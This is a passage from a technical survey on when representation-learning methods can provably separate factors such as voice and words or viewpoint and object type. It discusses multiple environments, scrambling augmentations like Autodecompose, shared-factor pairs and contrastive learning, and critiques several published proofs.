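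The proof of the second part uses the fact that the true and learned models produce the same sample, g(p, c) = ĝ(p̂, ĉ), where p̂ is already known to depend only on p. Changing c therefore changes only ĉ, so the true and learned context directions coincide. Changing p moves the sample perpendicular to those directions in the true process, and the resulting change in p̂ does the same in the learned model. Any change in ĉ would move the sample along those directions, with nothing to cancel it, so ĉ cannot depend on p.

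In the rotated Gaussian example, a difference between the domains can rule out the rotated code. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian in both domains, while C has mean 0 in one and mean 2 in the other. The rotated code U = (P − C)/√2 then has mean 0 in the first domain and −1.41 in the second, so it can't be the property code, which must have the same distribution in both. If C had the same distribution in both domains, U would too, and comparing the domains would not rule it out.

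The domains must differ more than it first appears. If a set of combinations (p, c) has positive probability in all domains, and p alone does not determine which combinations belong to it, the condition requires the set to have different probabilities in at least two domains. In the example with means 0 and 2, contexts between 0 and 2 make up 48% of both domains, which breaks the condition. For continuous contexts, Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that some set breaks the condition for any finite number of domains.

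The theorem would also hold under a weaker condition that covers only the sets a learned property code could single out, but the two fair bits violate that condition too. Suppose the word is "no" in 20% of the recordings in one domain and 60% in another, and the two voices are equally common for each word. Then P XOR C equals 1 in half of the recordings in both domains, so matching distributions across domains can't exclude it.

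The paper also covers derivatives that are only nearly perpendicular. If the angle between the property and context directions can be up to ξ less than 90 degrees, the property code is unaffected, but the context code can contain some information about the property. The bound on this leakage grows with sin ξ and with the strength of the property's effect on the sample.

The experiments used image generators trained with a penalty that estimates the angle from random probes, because computing the full Jacobian would take too much computation. On translation between kinds of animals, the method scored 7.1 on FID, a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), against 10.5 for the best competitor. On translation between male and female faces, it scored 12.9 against 14.3. Without the penalty, changing only the pose of a generated wild animal could turn a tiger into a leopard.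 This example is more direct evidence about recovery of the factors than the scores, which measure image quality, but it comes from a few selected pictures.

### How many environments are enough?

A domain is one kind of *environment*, a known condition under which someone collected a set of samples. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a general account of what environments reveal. Each environment, or attribute, a changes the distribution of the latent factors z = (p, c), while the process g stays the same. The central quantity is the log-ratio

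Δ_a(z) = log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀),

where a₀ is a baseline environment. Because g is the same in both, Δ_a(z) equals log p(x | a) − log p(x | a₀) for the sample x = g(z). The data determine this quantity, so any two models that fit must agree on it.

In their running example, p(z | a) is proportional to q(z) exp(f(a)·z), where q is a fixed density and f(a) is a list of k numbers for k factors. The log-ratio of p(z | a) to p(z | a₀) is then (f(a) − f(a₀))·z plus a constant, so each additional environment gives one linear equation that ties a rival's factors to the true ones. With k independent equations, the rival's factors must be an affine function of the true ones. Getting k equations takes at least k + 1 environments, so three for pitch and speed. With fewer environments, only the part of z that the equations cover is determined.

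An affine map can still mix the factors. If P and C are Gaussians with variance 1 and the environments only shift their means, then U and V are also Gaussians with variance 1 and shifted means. U and V therefore fit the data as well as P and C do, however many environments there are. Yi and colleagues recover an earlier result of this kind for models of how perturbations affect a system. That result leaves an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation, undetermined.

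Differences between environments can rule out the rotation. Suppose one environment doubles the variance of pitch but leaves the variance of speed unchanged. The covariance of U and V becomes (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so they cannot be the factors in a model that requires factors to be independent within each environment. In general, if the factors are independent in every environment and the environments vary enough, only the factors' order and an invertible rescaling of each remain undetermined.

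In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim only to recover selected concepts. A concept is a direction a in the latent space, and its value at a latent point z is a·z. An environment is a data set filtered, with noise, for a concept at some value, such as images of dark red objects. The unfiltered distribution can be almost anything. They need n + 2 environments to learn n one-dimensional concepts. Most earlier guarantees, they note, need about as many environments as the latent space has dimensions, which is often far more than n + 2.

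Filtering for pitch gives a log-ratio that depends only on pitch, up to a constant. An alternative model may rotate the whole latent space, but it must then also rotate the direction a, so the concept's value, a·z, stays the same. The rotation doesn't matter here because the goal is to recover that value, not the coordinates.

| Result | Environments needed | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
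| *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* | two or more, if their contexts differ enough | an invertible relabelling of each code |
| Yi and colleagues, k factors | at least k + 1 | an affine map, which can mix the factors |
| Rajendran and colleagues, n concepts | n + 2 | order, scale and shift of the concept values |

Earlier methods for unaligned domains that required all latent coordinates to be independent needed 2d + 1 domains for a d-dimensional context. This number is not directly comparable with those for methods that make different assumptions.

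### Can anyone check these assumptions?

A restriction on g can be false even when a decoder that satisfies it fits the data perfectly. Suppose the true process is x = ((p − c)/√2, (p + c)/√2), which violates Type D. A decoder that copies its two codes into x satisfies Type D and fits every sample, but its codes are U and V, not p and c. The theorem doesn't apply, and we can't tell that from the data. However, if no Type D decoder can reproduce the samples, the true process isn't Type D.

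Simon and colleagues present functional orthogonality as a definition of a factor, not as a property to verify in a data set. But the definition depends on how one records the sample. For example, the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but measuring the first coordinate in units half as large turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. Pitch and speed might therefore count as factors of a waveform but not of its spectrogram.

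Simon and colleagues warn that real data may violate the box assumption. Altitude and temperature could take any combination, since a room on a mountain can be heated, but a data set of outdoor measurements would lack many of these combinations. Simon and colleagues also state that their conditions do not make dependent factors with unbounded ranges identifiable, and that enforcing perpendicular derivatives in large models is an open problem.

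Assumptions about environments are easier to check, though only in part. The log-ratios are functions of x, so one can estimate them by training a classifier to tell each environment from the baseline. In Yi and colleagues' exponential example with k factors, the environments vary enough if k of the estimated log-ratios are linearly independent, up to constants.

We cannot tell from the data whether an environment changed only what it was supposed to change. Suppose one studio recorded more children than another, but someone treats the two studios as domains with the same mix of voices. The distribution of pitch then differs between the domains, so a method that requires the property code to have the same distribution in both must move at least some of the pitch information into the context code.

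## How do two encoders learn the separation when each factor can be scrambled?

Another way to single out one split is to know how to change one factor of a sample while leaving the other alone. Shuffling a recording in time garbles the words but leaves the voice recognisable, and shifting its pitch does roughly the opposite. Bonyadi built Autodecompose on two random transformations of this kind. Call them S_C, which scrambles the context and keeps the property, and S_P, which scrambles the property and keeps the context. Training repeats five steps:

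1. Pick a recording x.
2. Make two altered copies, S_C(x) and S_P(x), with fresh random choices each time.
3. Compute z_P = E_P(S_C(x)) and z_C = E_C(S_P(x)).
4. Compute x̂ = D(z_P, z_C) and measure its distance L from the original x.
5. Adjust all three networks to reduce that distance.

The training objective is therefore

min E[ L(x, D(E_P(S_C(x)), E_C(S_P(x)))) ],

where the minimum is over the two encoders and the decoder, and the average is over recordings and random choices. It has no labels and no penalty for dependence between the codes. The property encoder never receives the original words and the context encoder never receives the original voice, so the decoder needs both codes.

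Autodecompose works on mel spectrograms, which are tables of a sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. Each sample covers about one second in 64 time steps and 80 bands. S_C cuts the spectrogram at a random moment and swaps the two parts, repeats this 5 to 20 times, and blanks out a few short spans of time. S_P stretches or shrinks the spectrogram along the frequency axis by 2% to 15% and blanks out up to 15 narrow groups of bands, but not the lowest ten bands, because they carry most of the speech content.

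### Why P XOR C no longer fits

In the example with two voices and two words, suppose S_C replaces the word with the result of a new coin toss C̃, and S_P replaces the voice with the result of another, P̃. The property encoder receives (P, C̃) and the context encoder receives (P̃, C). Neither input contains both original bits, so neither encoder can compute P XOR C.

The closest the property encoder can get to P XOR C is P XOR C̃. This is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the values of P and C, so it gives the decoder no information about the original recording. The context code has no information about P either, because P̃ and C are both independent of P. The decoder must therefore get the voice from the property code alone, and that code has to identify the voice whatever C̃ is. Of the 16 possible one-bit functions of (P, C̃), only P and 1 − P meet this requirement, which rules out all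 the mixed codes that fitted the unlabelled recordings. Scrambling also determines which code holds the voice, since the context encoder never receives the original voice.

### The theorem and its proof

Bonyadi defines property and context as functions of a sample that describe what an observer, usually a person, perceives in it. The distance L must reach its minimum exactly when two samples have the same property and the same context. Property and context must also be independent, which Bonyadi takes to mean that neither can be calculated from the other, and the scrambled factor's original value must not be calculable from the altered copy. The theorem is that if L is at its minimum for every sample, there is a function H with H(E_P(x)) = p, so the property code is sufficient to recover the property.

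The proof is by contradiction:

1. Since L is at its minimum, x̂ has the same property and context as x.
2. S_P randomises the property, and E_C is a fixed function, so nobody can calculate the original p from the context code.
3. Suppose that no function H recovers p from the property code. Then both codes are independent of p.
4. The decoder's output is then independent of p too, which contradicts step 1.

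Step 3 wrongly assumes that a code is independent of p if p cannot be recovered from it. A code that distinguishes voice A from voices B and D but confuses B with D is neither sufficient nor independent of the voice. Step 4 also has a gap, because two codes can reveal P together when neither does alone, as with P XOR C and C. Both gaps can be closed when the scrambling is perfect and P and C are independent. The context code then depends only on C and fresh randomness, so it is independent of the voice and the property code taken together, and the property code must distinguish all voices by itself.

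Step 2 is the more serious problem because scrambling removes the voice from the copy but leaves the words, which predict the voice if the two are correlated. Suppose voice A always says "yes" and voice B always says "no". After S_P randomises the voice, the word still identifies the original voice. The context encoder can pass on the word, the property encoder can output a constant, and the decoder still rebuilds every recording.

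Bonyadi's definitions exclude this case because one can calculate the voice from the copy. But if the test is "cannot be calculated", they don't exclude weaker correlations. If the word matches the voice in 90% of recordings, one cannot calculate the voice from the word with certainty, but the word still supplies 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the voice.

LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection on which Bonyadi trained and tested, has such a correlation. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) transcribed the recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud. This is close to an ideal S_P, because only the original speaker's choice of words survives. A speaker-recognition network trained on this speech still did better than guessing. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate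 at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, was 34.8%, where 50% is guessing and 0% is perfect. On a collection of spontaneous conversations, the figure was 45.9%. The LibriSpeech speakers usually read different books, and the easiest speaker to identify was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, from 1899. Autodecompose receives only about a second of speech at a time, so it has much less vocabulary to exploit than this network, which compared whole utterances.

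### Which values must the code tell apart?

Exact reconstruction can force the property code to be sufficient even without independence. Suppose the data contain a sentence c spoken in two voices, p and p′. The recordings g(p, c) and g(p′, c) differ only in voice, so if S_P scrambles perfectly, their scrambled copies have the same distribution, and the context encoder can output the same code for both. If the property encoder could also output the same code for both, the decoder could receive identical inputs for two different recordings and would reconstruct at least one of them incorrectly. So p and p′ need different property codes.

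This argument fails if no sentence occurs with both voices, because the context code can identify the sentence, and the decoder can then infer which of the two voices is possible. The property code must therefore distinguish two property values only if some context occurs with both. This is the *co-occurrence condition*. Likewise, the context code must distinguish two contexts only if some property value occurs with both.

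This rule also appears in information theory, in a problem where one person compresses a message for a recipient who already has some related *side information* and must recover the message without error. *On the Linearization of Optimal Rates* (Charpenay, Le Treust and Roumy, 2024) describes a graph that Witsenhausen drew for this problem, with a line between two messages whenever some value of the side information can occur with both. Messages joined by a line need different codes, so an error-free code amounts to a colouring of the graph. In Autodecompose, the property corresponds to the message and the context code to the side information.

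Suppose Ann reads chapters 1 and 2 of a book, Ben reads 2 and 3, and Cat reads 3 and 4. Ann and Ben share a chapter, and so do Ben and Cat, but Ann and Cat do not. Two property codes are enough for the decoder, 0 for Ann and Cat and 1 for Ben. It never confuses Ann with Cat, because code 0 with chapter 2 must be Ann and code 0 with chapter 3 must be Cat. But a speaker-recognition system that uses only the property code can't tell Ann from Cat, even though training reached zero loss. To prevent this, every pair of voices needs a chapter in common, not just a chain of shared chapters connecting them.

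Independence is one way to guarantee this, because then every context occurs with every property value. A theorem in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) about splitting text embeddings into content and style assumes that the two are independent. The proof that different contents get different codes relies on any two contents sharing a style, which follows from independence. The resulting content and style codes are each unique up to a one-to-one relabelling.

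The co-occurrence condition depends on which combinations occur, not how often, so it is fragile in practice. Suppose both voices say both words, but each voice says its usual word in 99% of recordings. Exact reconstruction still requires a sufficient property code. But with a constant property code, a decoder that guesses the voice from the word is wrong in only 1% of recordings, compared with 50% if voice and word were independent. A useful property code therefore reduces the reconstruction error only slightly, which gives training little pressure to learn one. Penalties designed for correlated factors are meant to address this problem.

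### What an encoder does with an unscrambled recording

In the two-bit example, a property code with room for two bits can hold both P and C̃, and the loss is still zero because the decoder ignores C̃. In the extreme case, both encoders copy their input, and the decoder takes the voice from one copy and the word from the other. The theorem still holds, because it is only about sufficiency. However, Bonyadi also concludes that the property encoder cannot represent the context, since S_C has randomised it. That is true of codes computed from perfectly scrambled copies, for which I(Z_P;C|P) = 0 whatever the encoder does. But people usually apply a trained encoder to the original recording, and an encoder that learned to pass on the fake word then passes on the real one.

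One can prevent this by continuing to scramble the input after training, by training the encoder to give two scrambled copies of the same recording the same code, as contrastive learning does, or by making the code too small to hold anything unnecessary. *Unsupervised Part-Based Disentangling of Object Shape and Appearance* (Lorenz, Bereska and colleagues, 2019) limits the code in this last way, in an earlier method for images with the same basic design. A shape encoder receives a copy with altered colours, an appearance encoder receives a spatially warped copy, and a decoder rebuilds the original. The shape encoder outputs a map for each part of the object, but the decoder receives only the position and spread of each map, so other details in the maps cannot reach it. A second loss term requires the shape code to move with the warp.

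Lorenz and colleagues tested the codes by generating images of one person in another person's pose. A network trained to recognise people identified the right person slightly more reliably in these images than in images from VU-Net, a method that uses pose labels (mean average precision 90.3% against 88.7%). Pose was less accurate, as a pose estimator found 85.6% of body points within 2.5% of the image diagonal from their intended positions, compared with 95.2% for VU-Net. These scores measure whether swapping codes has the intended effect, but they would not reveal information in a code that the decoder does not use.

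### The Autodecompose experiments

Bonyadi trained Autodecompose without labels on about 12 hours of LibriSpeech from 30 speakers, or on about 24 hours of meetings and panel discussions from YouTube. To test a code, he trained a linear classifier to recognise speakers from it, using 10 to 120 seconds of labelled speech, and scored the classifier on the remaining recordings. Before some tests, he continued the unlabelled training on the test speakers' recordings. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications into one number with a maximum of 100.

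| Code | Unlabelled training data | Further training on test speakers | 10 s of labels | 120 s of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voice | LibriSpeech, same speakers | no | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| voice | LibriSpeech, other speakers | no | 93.1 | 97.9 |
| voice | LibriSpeech, other speakers | yes | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| voice | YouTube | no | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| voice | YouTube | yes | 96.7 | 99.0 |
| context | YouTube | no | 25.1 | 52.9 |
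| context | LibriSpeech, other speakers | yes | 22.7 | 45.1 |

The voice code clearly holds a lot of information about the speaker. In a separate test on 40 speakers, it scored 97.6 with 10 seconds of labels, against 95.7 for TDNN and 93.9 for GE2E, two networks trained with speaker labels. But that version had continued training, without labels, on all the test recordings, including the ones used for scoring. Without this step it scored 90.1, below both networks. In another test, a large model was trained from scratch on only 60 seconds of speech from three speakers. A classifier with 10 seconds of labels per speaker then scored 98.6 on their other recordings.

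The context code, by contrast, leaks substantial information about the voice. Guessing among 30 speakers would score about 3, but this code scores between 22.7 and 52.9. The scores rise steadily with more labels, which suggests that the information is there but harder for a linear classifier to extract. Bonyadi nevertheless concludes that the context encoder ignores the voice. He did find that its code is better than the voice code or the raw spectrogram for recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The experiments don't show whether the voice leaks because the encoder passes on whatever it receives, because words predict speakers, or because S_P doesn't scramble the voice completely.

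### Scrambling that leaves a remainder

A pitch shift changes the pitch of a voice but not its accent. We can model the property as two fair bits, P₁ for pitch and P₂ for accent, with P₁, P₂ and the bit C independent. S_P randomises only P₁, so the context encoder receives the accent along with the word. The property encoder also receives the accent, since S_C keeps the whole voice. The loss doesn't determine which code should carry the accent, and each of the following pairs gives perfect reconstruction.

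| Property code | Context code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P₁, P₂ | C | the intended split |
| P₁ | C, P₂ | the accent moves to the context code |
| P₁, P₂ | C, P₂ | both codes hold the accent |
| P₁ XOR P₂ | C, P₂ | the property code alone reveals neither pitch nor accent |
| P₁, P₂ | C XOR P₂ | the context code alone does not reveal the word |

The XOR problem returns in the last two rows. Scrambling rules out a mixture only if the encoder's copy lacks one of the mixed factors, and both encoders receive the accent.

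In practice, the sizes of the codes strongly influence where the remainder goes. *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents SpeechSplit, which has separate encoders for words, rhythm and pitch and gives the decoder the speaker's identity as a label. SpeechSplit randomly stretches and squeezes segments of the input to the word and pitch encoders, which disturbs the rhythm but doesn't erase it. Qian and colleagues assume that any two rhythms have a nonzero probability of becoming identical after this stretching. When two rhythms become identical, the word and pitch encoders have no information that distinguishes them. The rhythm encoder has no information about when this happens, so it has to pass on the full rhythm. If its output is narrow enough, it has no room for anything else.

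When Qian and colleagues made the rhythm encoder's output too wide, listeners heard rhythm, pitch and timbre (the characteristic sound of a voice) all change when only the rhythm code was replaced with that of another recording, as this reasoning predicts. Replacing the pitch or the speaker label changed nothing. Their theorem assumes that words, rhythm, pitch and speaker are independent and that each code has exactly the entropy of its factor, conditions Qian and colleagues call relatively stringent. These conditions still allow some mixing of factors. For example, if words and pitch are each one fair bit, the word code can be their XOR, which also has one bit of entropy.

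The same reasoning applies to a pitch shift of limited size. Suppose S_P multiplies the pitch by a random factor between 0.85 and 1.15. Copies of a voice at 100 hertz then range from 85 to 115 hertz, copies of one at 120 hertz from 102 to 138, and copies of one at 140 hertz from 119 to 161. The ranges for the 100 and 120 hertz voices overlap, so the property code must distinguish these voices if they share a sentence. The ranges for the 100 and 140 hertz voices do not overlap, so the context encoder can always tell them apart. The loss therefore allows the context code to carry a rough estimate of pitch and the property code to carry only the fine detail.

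Stronger scrambling leaves less of the scrambled factor in the recording. *Neural Analysis and Synthesis* (2021) describes a system that randomly shifts the vocal tract resonances in a recording, changes its pitch and reshapes its frequency spectrum with an equaliser. Its developers added these changes after finding that a network could easily rebuild the spectrogram from a standard set of speech features that they had wanted to represent only the words.

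None of these three changes is aimed at accent, and narrow codes don't reliably remove it either. In *TVTSyn*, Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder for spoken content, compressed its output from 512 numbers to 8, and rounded the result to one of 4,096 standard values. In two-dimensional plots of the codes, the clusters for individual speakers became much looser, but native and non-native speakers remained separate. They argue that a foreign accent changes the content itself, because speakers substitute some sounds for others and stress syllables differently. On that view, the accent belongs partly to the context, so its presence there is not leakage.

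### Choosing the transformations is supervision

Autodecompose needs no labels, but its transformations supply the information that labels would otherwise provide. In the two-bit example, S_C could be replaced with a transformation that changes both the voice and the word with probability 1/2, and otherwise changes neither. This scrambles the word but preserves Q = P XOR C. The original S_P still preserves the word and randomises the voice, so it also randomises Q. The same networks, trained with the same loss on the same four recordings, now learn Q as the property code. The information that the property was the voice came only from the person who chose the original transformations.

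*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) studies three losses that train an encoder to give altered copies of a sample similar codes. It proves that for any target representation of the data, one can construct transformations that make training with these losses produce it, up to an invertible affine map. One transformation, plus the option of leaving the sample unchanged, is enough. The proof covers kernel-based encoders, which are mathematically simpler than neural networks, and losses without a decoder, so it does not apply directly to Autodecompose.

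More unlabelled data doesn't remove the need for good transformations. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) showed that learning from transformed copies reaches the best possible performance as the data grows only if the transformations sufficiently match the irrelevant features. When those features are large, this requirement is stricter for methods that reconstruct the sample than for methods that compare codes.

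Even a carefully chosen pair of transformations may define a somewhat different property from the one intended. For Autodecompose, the property is in effect whatever survives shuffling in time but not changes along the frequency axis. If a microphone boosts some frequencies throughout a recording, the boost survives shuffling just as the voice does, so training does not push the voice encoder to discard it. If each speaker always used their own microphone, the boost would even improve the speaker-recognition scores.

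## What do pairs of samples that share one factor identify?

Scrambling works only for factors that someone knows how to scramble. A pitch shift disguises a voice, but no simple edit of a photograph shows the same car from another side. It is often easier to collect a *shared-factor pair*, two samples that have the same value of one factor. Nobody has to label that value. Two photographs of one car share the car, two clips of one speaker share the voice, and recordings of two people reading the same sentence share the words.

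The other sample in a pair can be used in place of a scrambled copy. If Ann and Ben read the same sentence, Ben's recording can supply Ann's words with his voice in place of hers.

### Rebuilding a sample with its partner's code

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, trained encoders on pairs of images that show one car from two viewpoints. Here the viewpoint is the property and the type of car is the context, so a pair is x₁ = g(p₁, c) and x₂ = g(p₂, c). In each training step, the decoder rebuilds x₁ from its own property code and its partner's context code, and then does the same for x₂. The loss is

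L_AE = E[ |x₁ − D(E_P(x₁), E_C(x₂))|² + |x₂ − D(E_P(x₂), E_C(x₁))|² ].

Two-sided scrambling withholds the whole original sample from both encoders, but here the property encoder receives it and can copy the entire image into the property code. A decoder that ignores the context code then reaches zero loss. Szabó and colleagues call this the shortcut problem. A narrower property code prevents it, but finding the right width takes trial and error.

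Their alternative is an adversarial term. Let x₃ = g(p₃, c₃) be an unrelated image, and let the decoder produce a hybrid, x₃₁ = D(E_P(x₃), E_C(x₁)), which should show the car in x₁ from the viewpoint in x₃. A further network, the discriminator Dsc, receives either a real pair (x₁, x₂) or a fake pair (x₁, x₃₁) and learns to tell them apart:

L_GAN = E[log Dsc(x₁, x₂)] + E[log(1 − Dsc(x₁, x₃₁))].

The discriminator is trained to raise L_GAN, while the encoders and the decoder are trained to lower L_AE + λL_GAN, with λ = 1 in the experiments. Both images in a real pair always show the same type of car, so a perfect discriminator cannot distinguish hybrid pairs from real ones only if the hybrid also shows the type of car in x₁. The image x₃ has no information about that type. The decoder must therefore get that information from E_C(x₁), which makes the context code sufficient.

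As with scrambling, the property code may still hold a copy of the car that the decoder ignores.

Szabó and colleagues tested the term on about 3,000 car models, each rendered from 24 viewpoints. Without the term, hybrids got worse as the property code grew from 2 to 16 to 128 numbers, but with it they looked equally good at all three sizes.

### The mirrored viewpoint

Even when both losses reach their optimum, the property code can be wrong. Let the viewpoint V be an angle that is uniform between −π and π, and let there be two equally common types of car, C = 0 and C = 1, independent of V. Use C as the context code and

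T = V(2C − 1)

as the property code, so that T = V for cars of type 1 and T = −V for cars of type 0. The decoder is D(t, c) = g(t(2c − 1), c).

- **Reconstruction.** Since (2c − 1)² = 1, the decoder undoes the mirroring and rebuilds every image. Both images in a pair have the same context code, so swapping those codes changes nothing, and L_AE = 0.
- **Independence.** V and −V have the same uniform distribution, so T has the same distribution for both types of car.
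- **Hybrids.** The hybrid x₃₁ shows the car in x₁ from viewpoint V₃ if the two cars have the same type, and from −V₃ otherwise. Either way the viewpoint is uniform and independent of x₁, as in a real pair, so no discriminator can detect the fake.

Yet transferring a viewpoint between types fails. If the property code comes from a type 1 car seen from 30 degrees to the left, a type 0 car generated with that code appears from 30 degrees to the right. Szabó and colleagues call this the *reference ambiguity*, because each type of car has its own reference system. The code T is independent of the context, I(T;C) = 0, but not invariant to it. Someone who knows the viewpoint can tell the type of car from the sign of T, so I(T;C|V) = 1 bit.

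The general result requires only that two property values have the same probability. The construction swaps these two values in half of the contexts and leaves all other values unchanged. The formula in the published proof maps both values to the same one, which would make reconstruction impossible, but using a swap instead repairs the argument. For two fair bits, swapping the two voices whenever the word is "no" gives P XOR C.

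In practice, Szabó and colleagues did not observe the ambiguity on handwritten digits or on cars against a white background. When they put photographs behind the cars, some hybrids had the wrong viewpoint, though most were still right. They suspect that the more complex images caused the errors. Since the mirrored and correct codes have the same loss, the loss cannot explain the successes, which presumably come from the networks' tendency to give similar-looking images similar codes.

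### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two parts, which lets us state exactly what pairs guarantee. Suppose a trained decoder generates samples from random codes, and each sample x has a true property p(x) and a true context c(x).

- The property code is *consistent* if, with z_P fixed, a new random z_C never changes the true property: E|p(D(z_P, z_C)) − p(D(z_P, z_C′))|² = 0.
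- The property code is *restricted* to the property if, with z_C fixed, a new random z_P never changes the true context: E|c(D(z_P, z_C)) − c(D(z_P′, z_C))|² = 0.

A code that is both consistent and restricted disentangles its factor. The same definitions apply to encoders if codes and true factors swap roles. For an encoder, consistency is invariance, and anyone with pairs that share the property can check it without knowing the property's value.

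The mirrored viewpoint T is restricted, since changing T alone never changes the type of car. But it is not consistent, since changing the type of car while keeping T fixed also changes the true viewpoint.

Shu and colleagues derive a small calculus for samples with many factors, where I and J are sets of factors:

- Consistency for I is equivalent to restrictiveness for all the other factors.
- Neither consistency nor restrictiveness for I implies the other.
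- If consistency holds for I and for J, it also holds for their union and for their intersection. The same is true of restrictiveness.
- If every single factor has a consistent code, every factor is disentangled.

The intersection rule is useful because real pairs seldom share exactly one factor. Two clips from one recording session share the voice and the microphone. Two clips of one person reading the same sentence into different microphones share the voice and the sentence. Combining both kinds of pairs gives consistency for the voice alone.

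Their main theorem concerns a model whose generated pairs (one code shared, the other new) have the same distribution as the real pairs. The model is then consistent for the shared factor, in both its decoder and its encoder. The argument for pairs that share the context takes two steps:

1. Two real partners always have the same true context, so two generated partners do too. Generated partners have only the context code in common, so the context code determines the true context.
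2. The learned encoder gives two generated partners the same context code, so it also gives two real partners the same context code. Real partners have only the true context in common, so the true context determines the context code.

The learned context code and the true context determine each other, so the context is block-identified. Shu and colleagues also prove that the same pairs do not guarantee that the context code is restrictive or, equivalently, that the property code is consistent.

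For the two fair bits, pairs that share the word reduce the 24 ways of fitting single recordings to 8. Two recordings with the same second bit must contain the same word, so the second bit is C or 1 − C. For each of the two words, the first bit can then label the two voices in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

| Data that the model has to match | Ways that fit | Property code (up to a flip) | Context code (up to a flip) |
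|---|---|---|---|
| single recordings | 24 | P, C or P XOR C | P, C or P XOR C |
| pairs that share the word | 8 | P or P XOR C | C |
| pairs that share the voice | 8 | P | C or P XOR C |
| both kinds of pairs | 4 | P | C |

Pairs that share the voice rule out P XOR C as the voice code. A model with that code would keep P XOR C fixed within a pair and choose each word separately. Half of its pairs would then contain two different words and therefore two different voices, but the two samples in a real pair always have the same voice.

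Someone who wants only the voice code therefore doesn't need pairs that share the words. Pairs that share the voice are also easier to collect, because any two clips of one person will do. With only these pairs, the context code remains ambiguous.

Shu and colleagues checked their predictions with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. On images of simple 3D scenes, each kind of supervision generally produced the guarantee the calculus predicts. One of six tests of the intersection rule failed, and the team traced the failure to a network that had not learned to match the data. When trained on pairs for every factor, the networks disentangled all factors well on five data sets.

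Across 864 models trained on the 3D scenes, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though training targeted only one of them, for a single factor. Shu and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes from the networks' biases, and that it has led others to believe that labels or pairs for a factor are enough to disentangle it. The cars on white backgrounds fit the same explanation.

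### Augmented copies as pairs

An augmentation such as cropping or recolouring turns one image into a pair that shares whatever the augmentation preserves. von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that learning from such pairs identifies the shared part, even if the rest depends on it. In their model, the original is x = g(p, c) and the augmented copy is x̃ = g(p, c̃). The main assumptions are:

- The property and the context are continuous, and their joint density is positive almost everywhere. The context may depend on the property in any way, including causally.
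- The process g is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The augmentation preserves p exactly and changes a random subset of the context's coordinates. Each coordinate has a positive probability of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in some small range.
- The learner knows the number n of coordinates in the property.

Three theorems then give block identification of the property for different learning methods. One method fits a generative model with the same structure to the pairs. Another trains a smooth, invertible encoder f to make its first n outputs agree for the two copies, minimising E|f(x)₁..ₙ − f(x̃)₁..ₙ|². The third drops invertibility, keeps all outputs between 0 and 1, and minimises

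E|f(x) − f(x̃)|² − H(f(x)).

The entropy term H rewards codes that spread out evenly, which rules out a constant code. This version is the closest to practice because popular contrastive methods approximate it as the number of images grows. These methods pull together the codes of two copies of one image and push apart the codes of different images.

All three proofs use the same contradiction. Let h(p, c) be the learned code as a function of the true property p and context c. At the optimum, h(p, c) = h(p, c̃) for almost every pair. Suppose h depended on some context coordinate at some point. Because h is smooth, it would also depend on that coordinate nearby. The augmentation changes the coordinate there with positive probability, which would give the two copies different codes and contradict the equality. So h depends only on p.

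It remains to show that h is invertible. For the entropy version, we can apply to p the same rank construction that produced rival codes for unlabelled data. The resulting code agrees for both copies and is perfectly uniform, so any code that minimizes the objective must have both properties. A smooth map that turns p into a uniform code with the same number of coordinates has to be invertible.

These objectives don't identify the context. In the theorem with an invertible encoder, the remaining outputs only have to preserve the information that the first n outputs lack, so if p and c are single numbers, they could encode c − p instead of c. The entropy version has no remaining outputs.

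In simulations with five property and five context coordinates, von Kügelgen and colleagues measured how well the learned property code predicts each factor, using R², where 1 means perfect prediction.

| Probability that a context coordinate changes | Dependence among the factors | R² for the property | R² for the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | none | 1.00 | 0.06 |
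| 0.75 | within each factor | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | within each factor, and context depends on property | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The score of 0.37 implies leakage. The property and the context are independent in that row, so a code that held only the property would score near zero. The 0.80 doesn't imply leakage, because there the context depends on the property and even a perfect property code would predict the context.

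A code with too few coordinates learned a mixture of the property's coordinates, while one with too many encoded context in the extra ones, because this raises the entropy.

Real augmentations do not fit the model exactly. The experiments used rendered 3D objects of seven classes with known positions, rotations and colours. When the scene's true factors were changed directly, the code always preserved the object's class (a score of 1.00). The class score was 0.42 with colour distortion of the finished image, 0.28 with large crops, and 0.97 with both. Crops alone leave the background colour intact, and the code predicted that colour perfectly (R² = 1.00), so the encoder had found a shared feature that was easier to learn than class. Rotating the image changes the object's position as well as its orientation.

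### Does independence identify the other factor?

Pairs that share the context identify the context code. The property code is then any code that, together with the context code, allows reconstruction. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) claim in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that this also identifies the property code if the true property and context are independent, but that conclusion may not follow.

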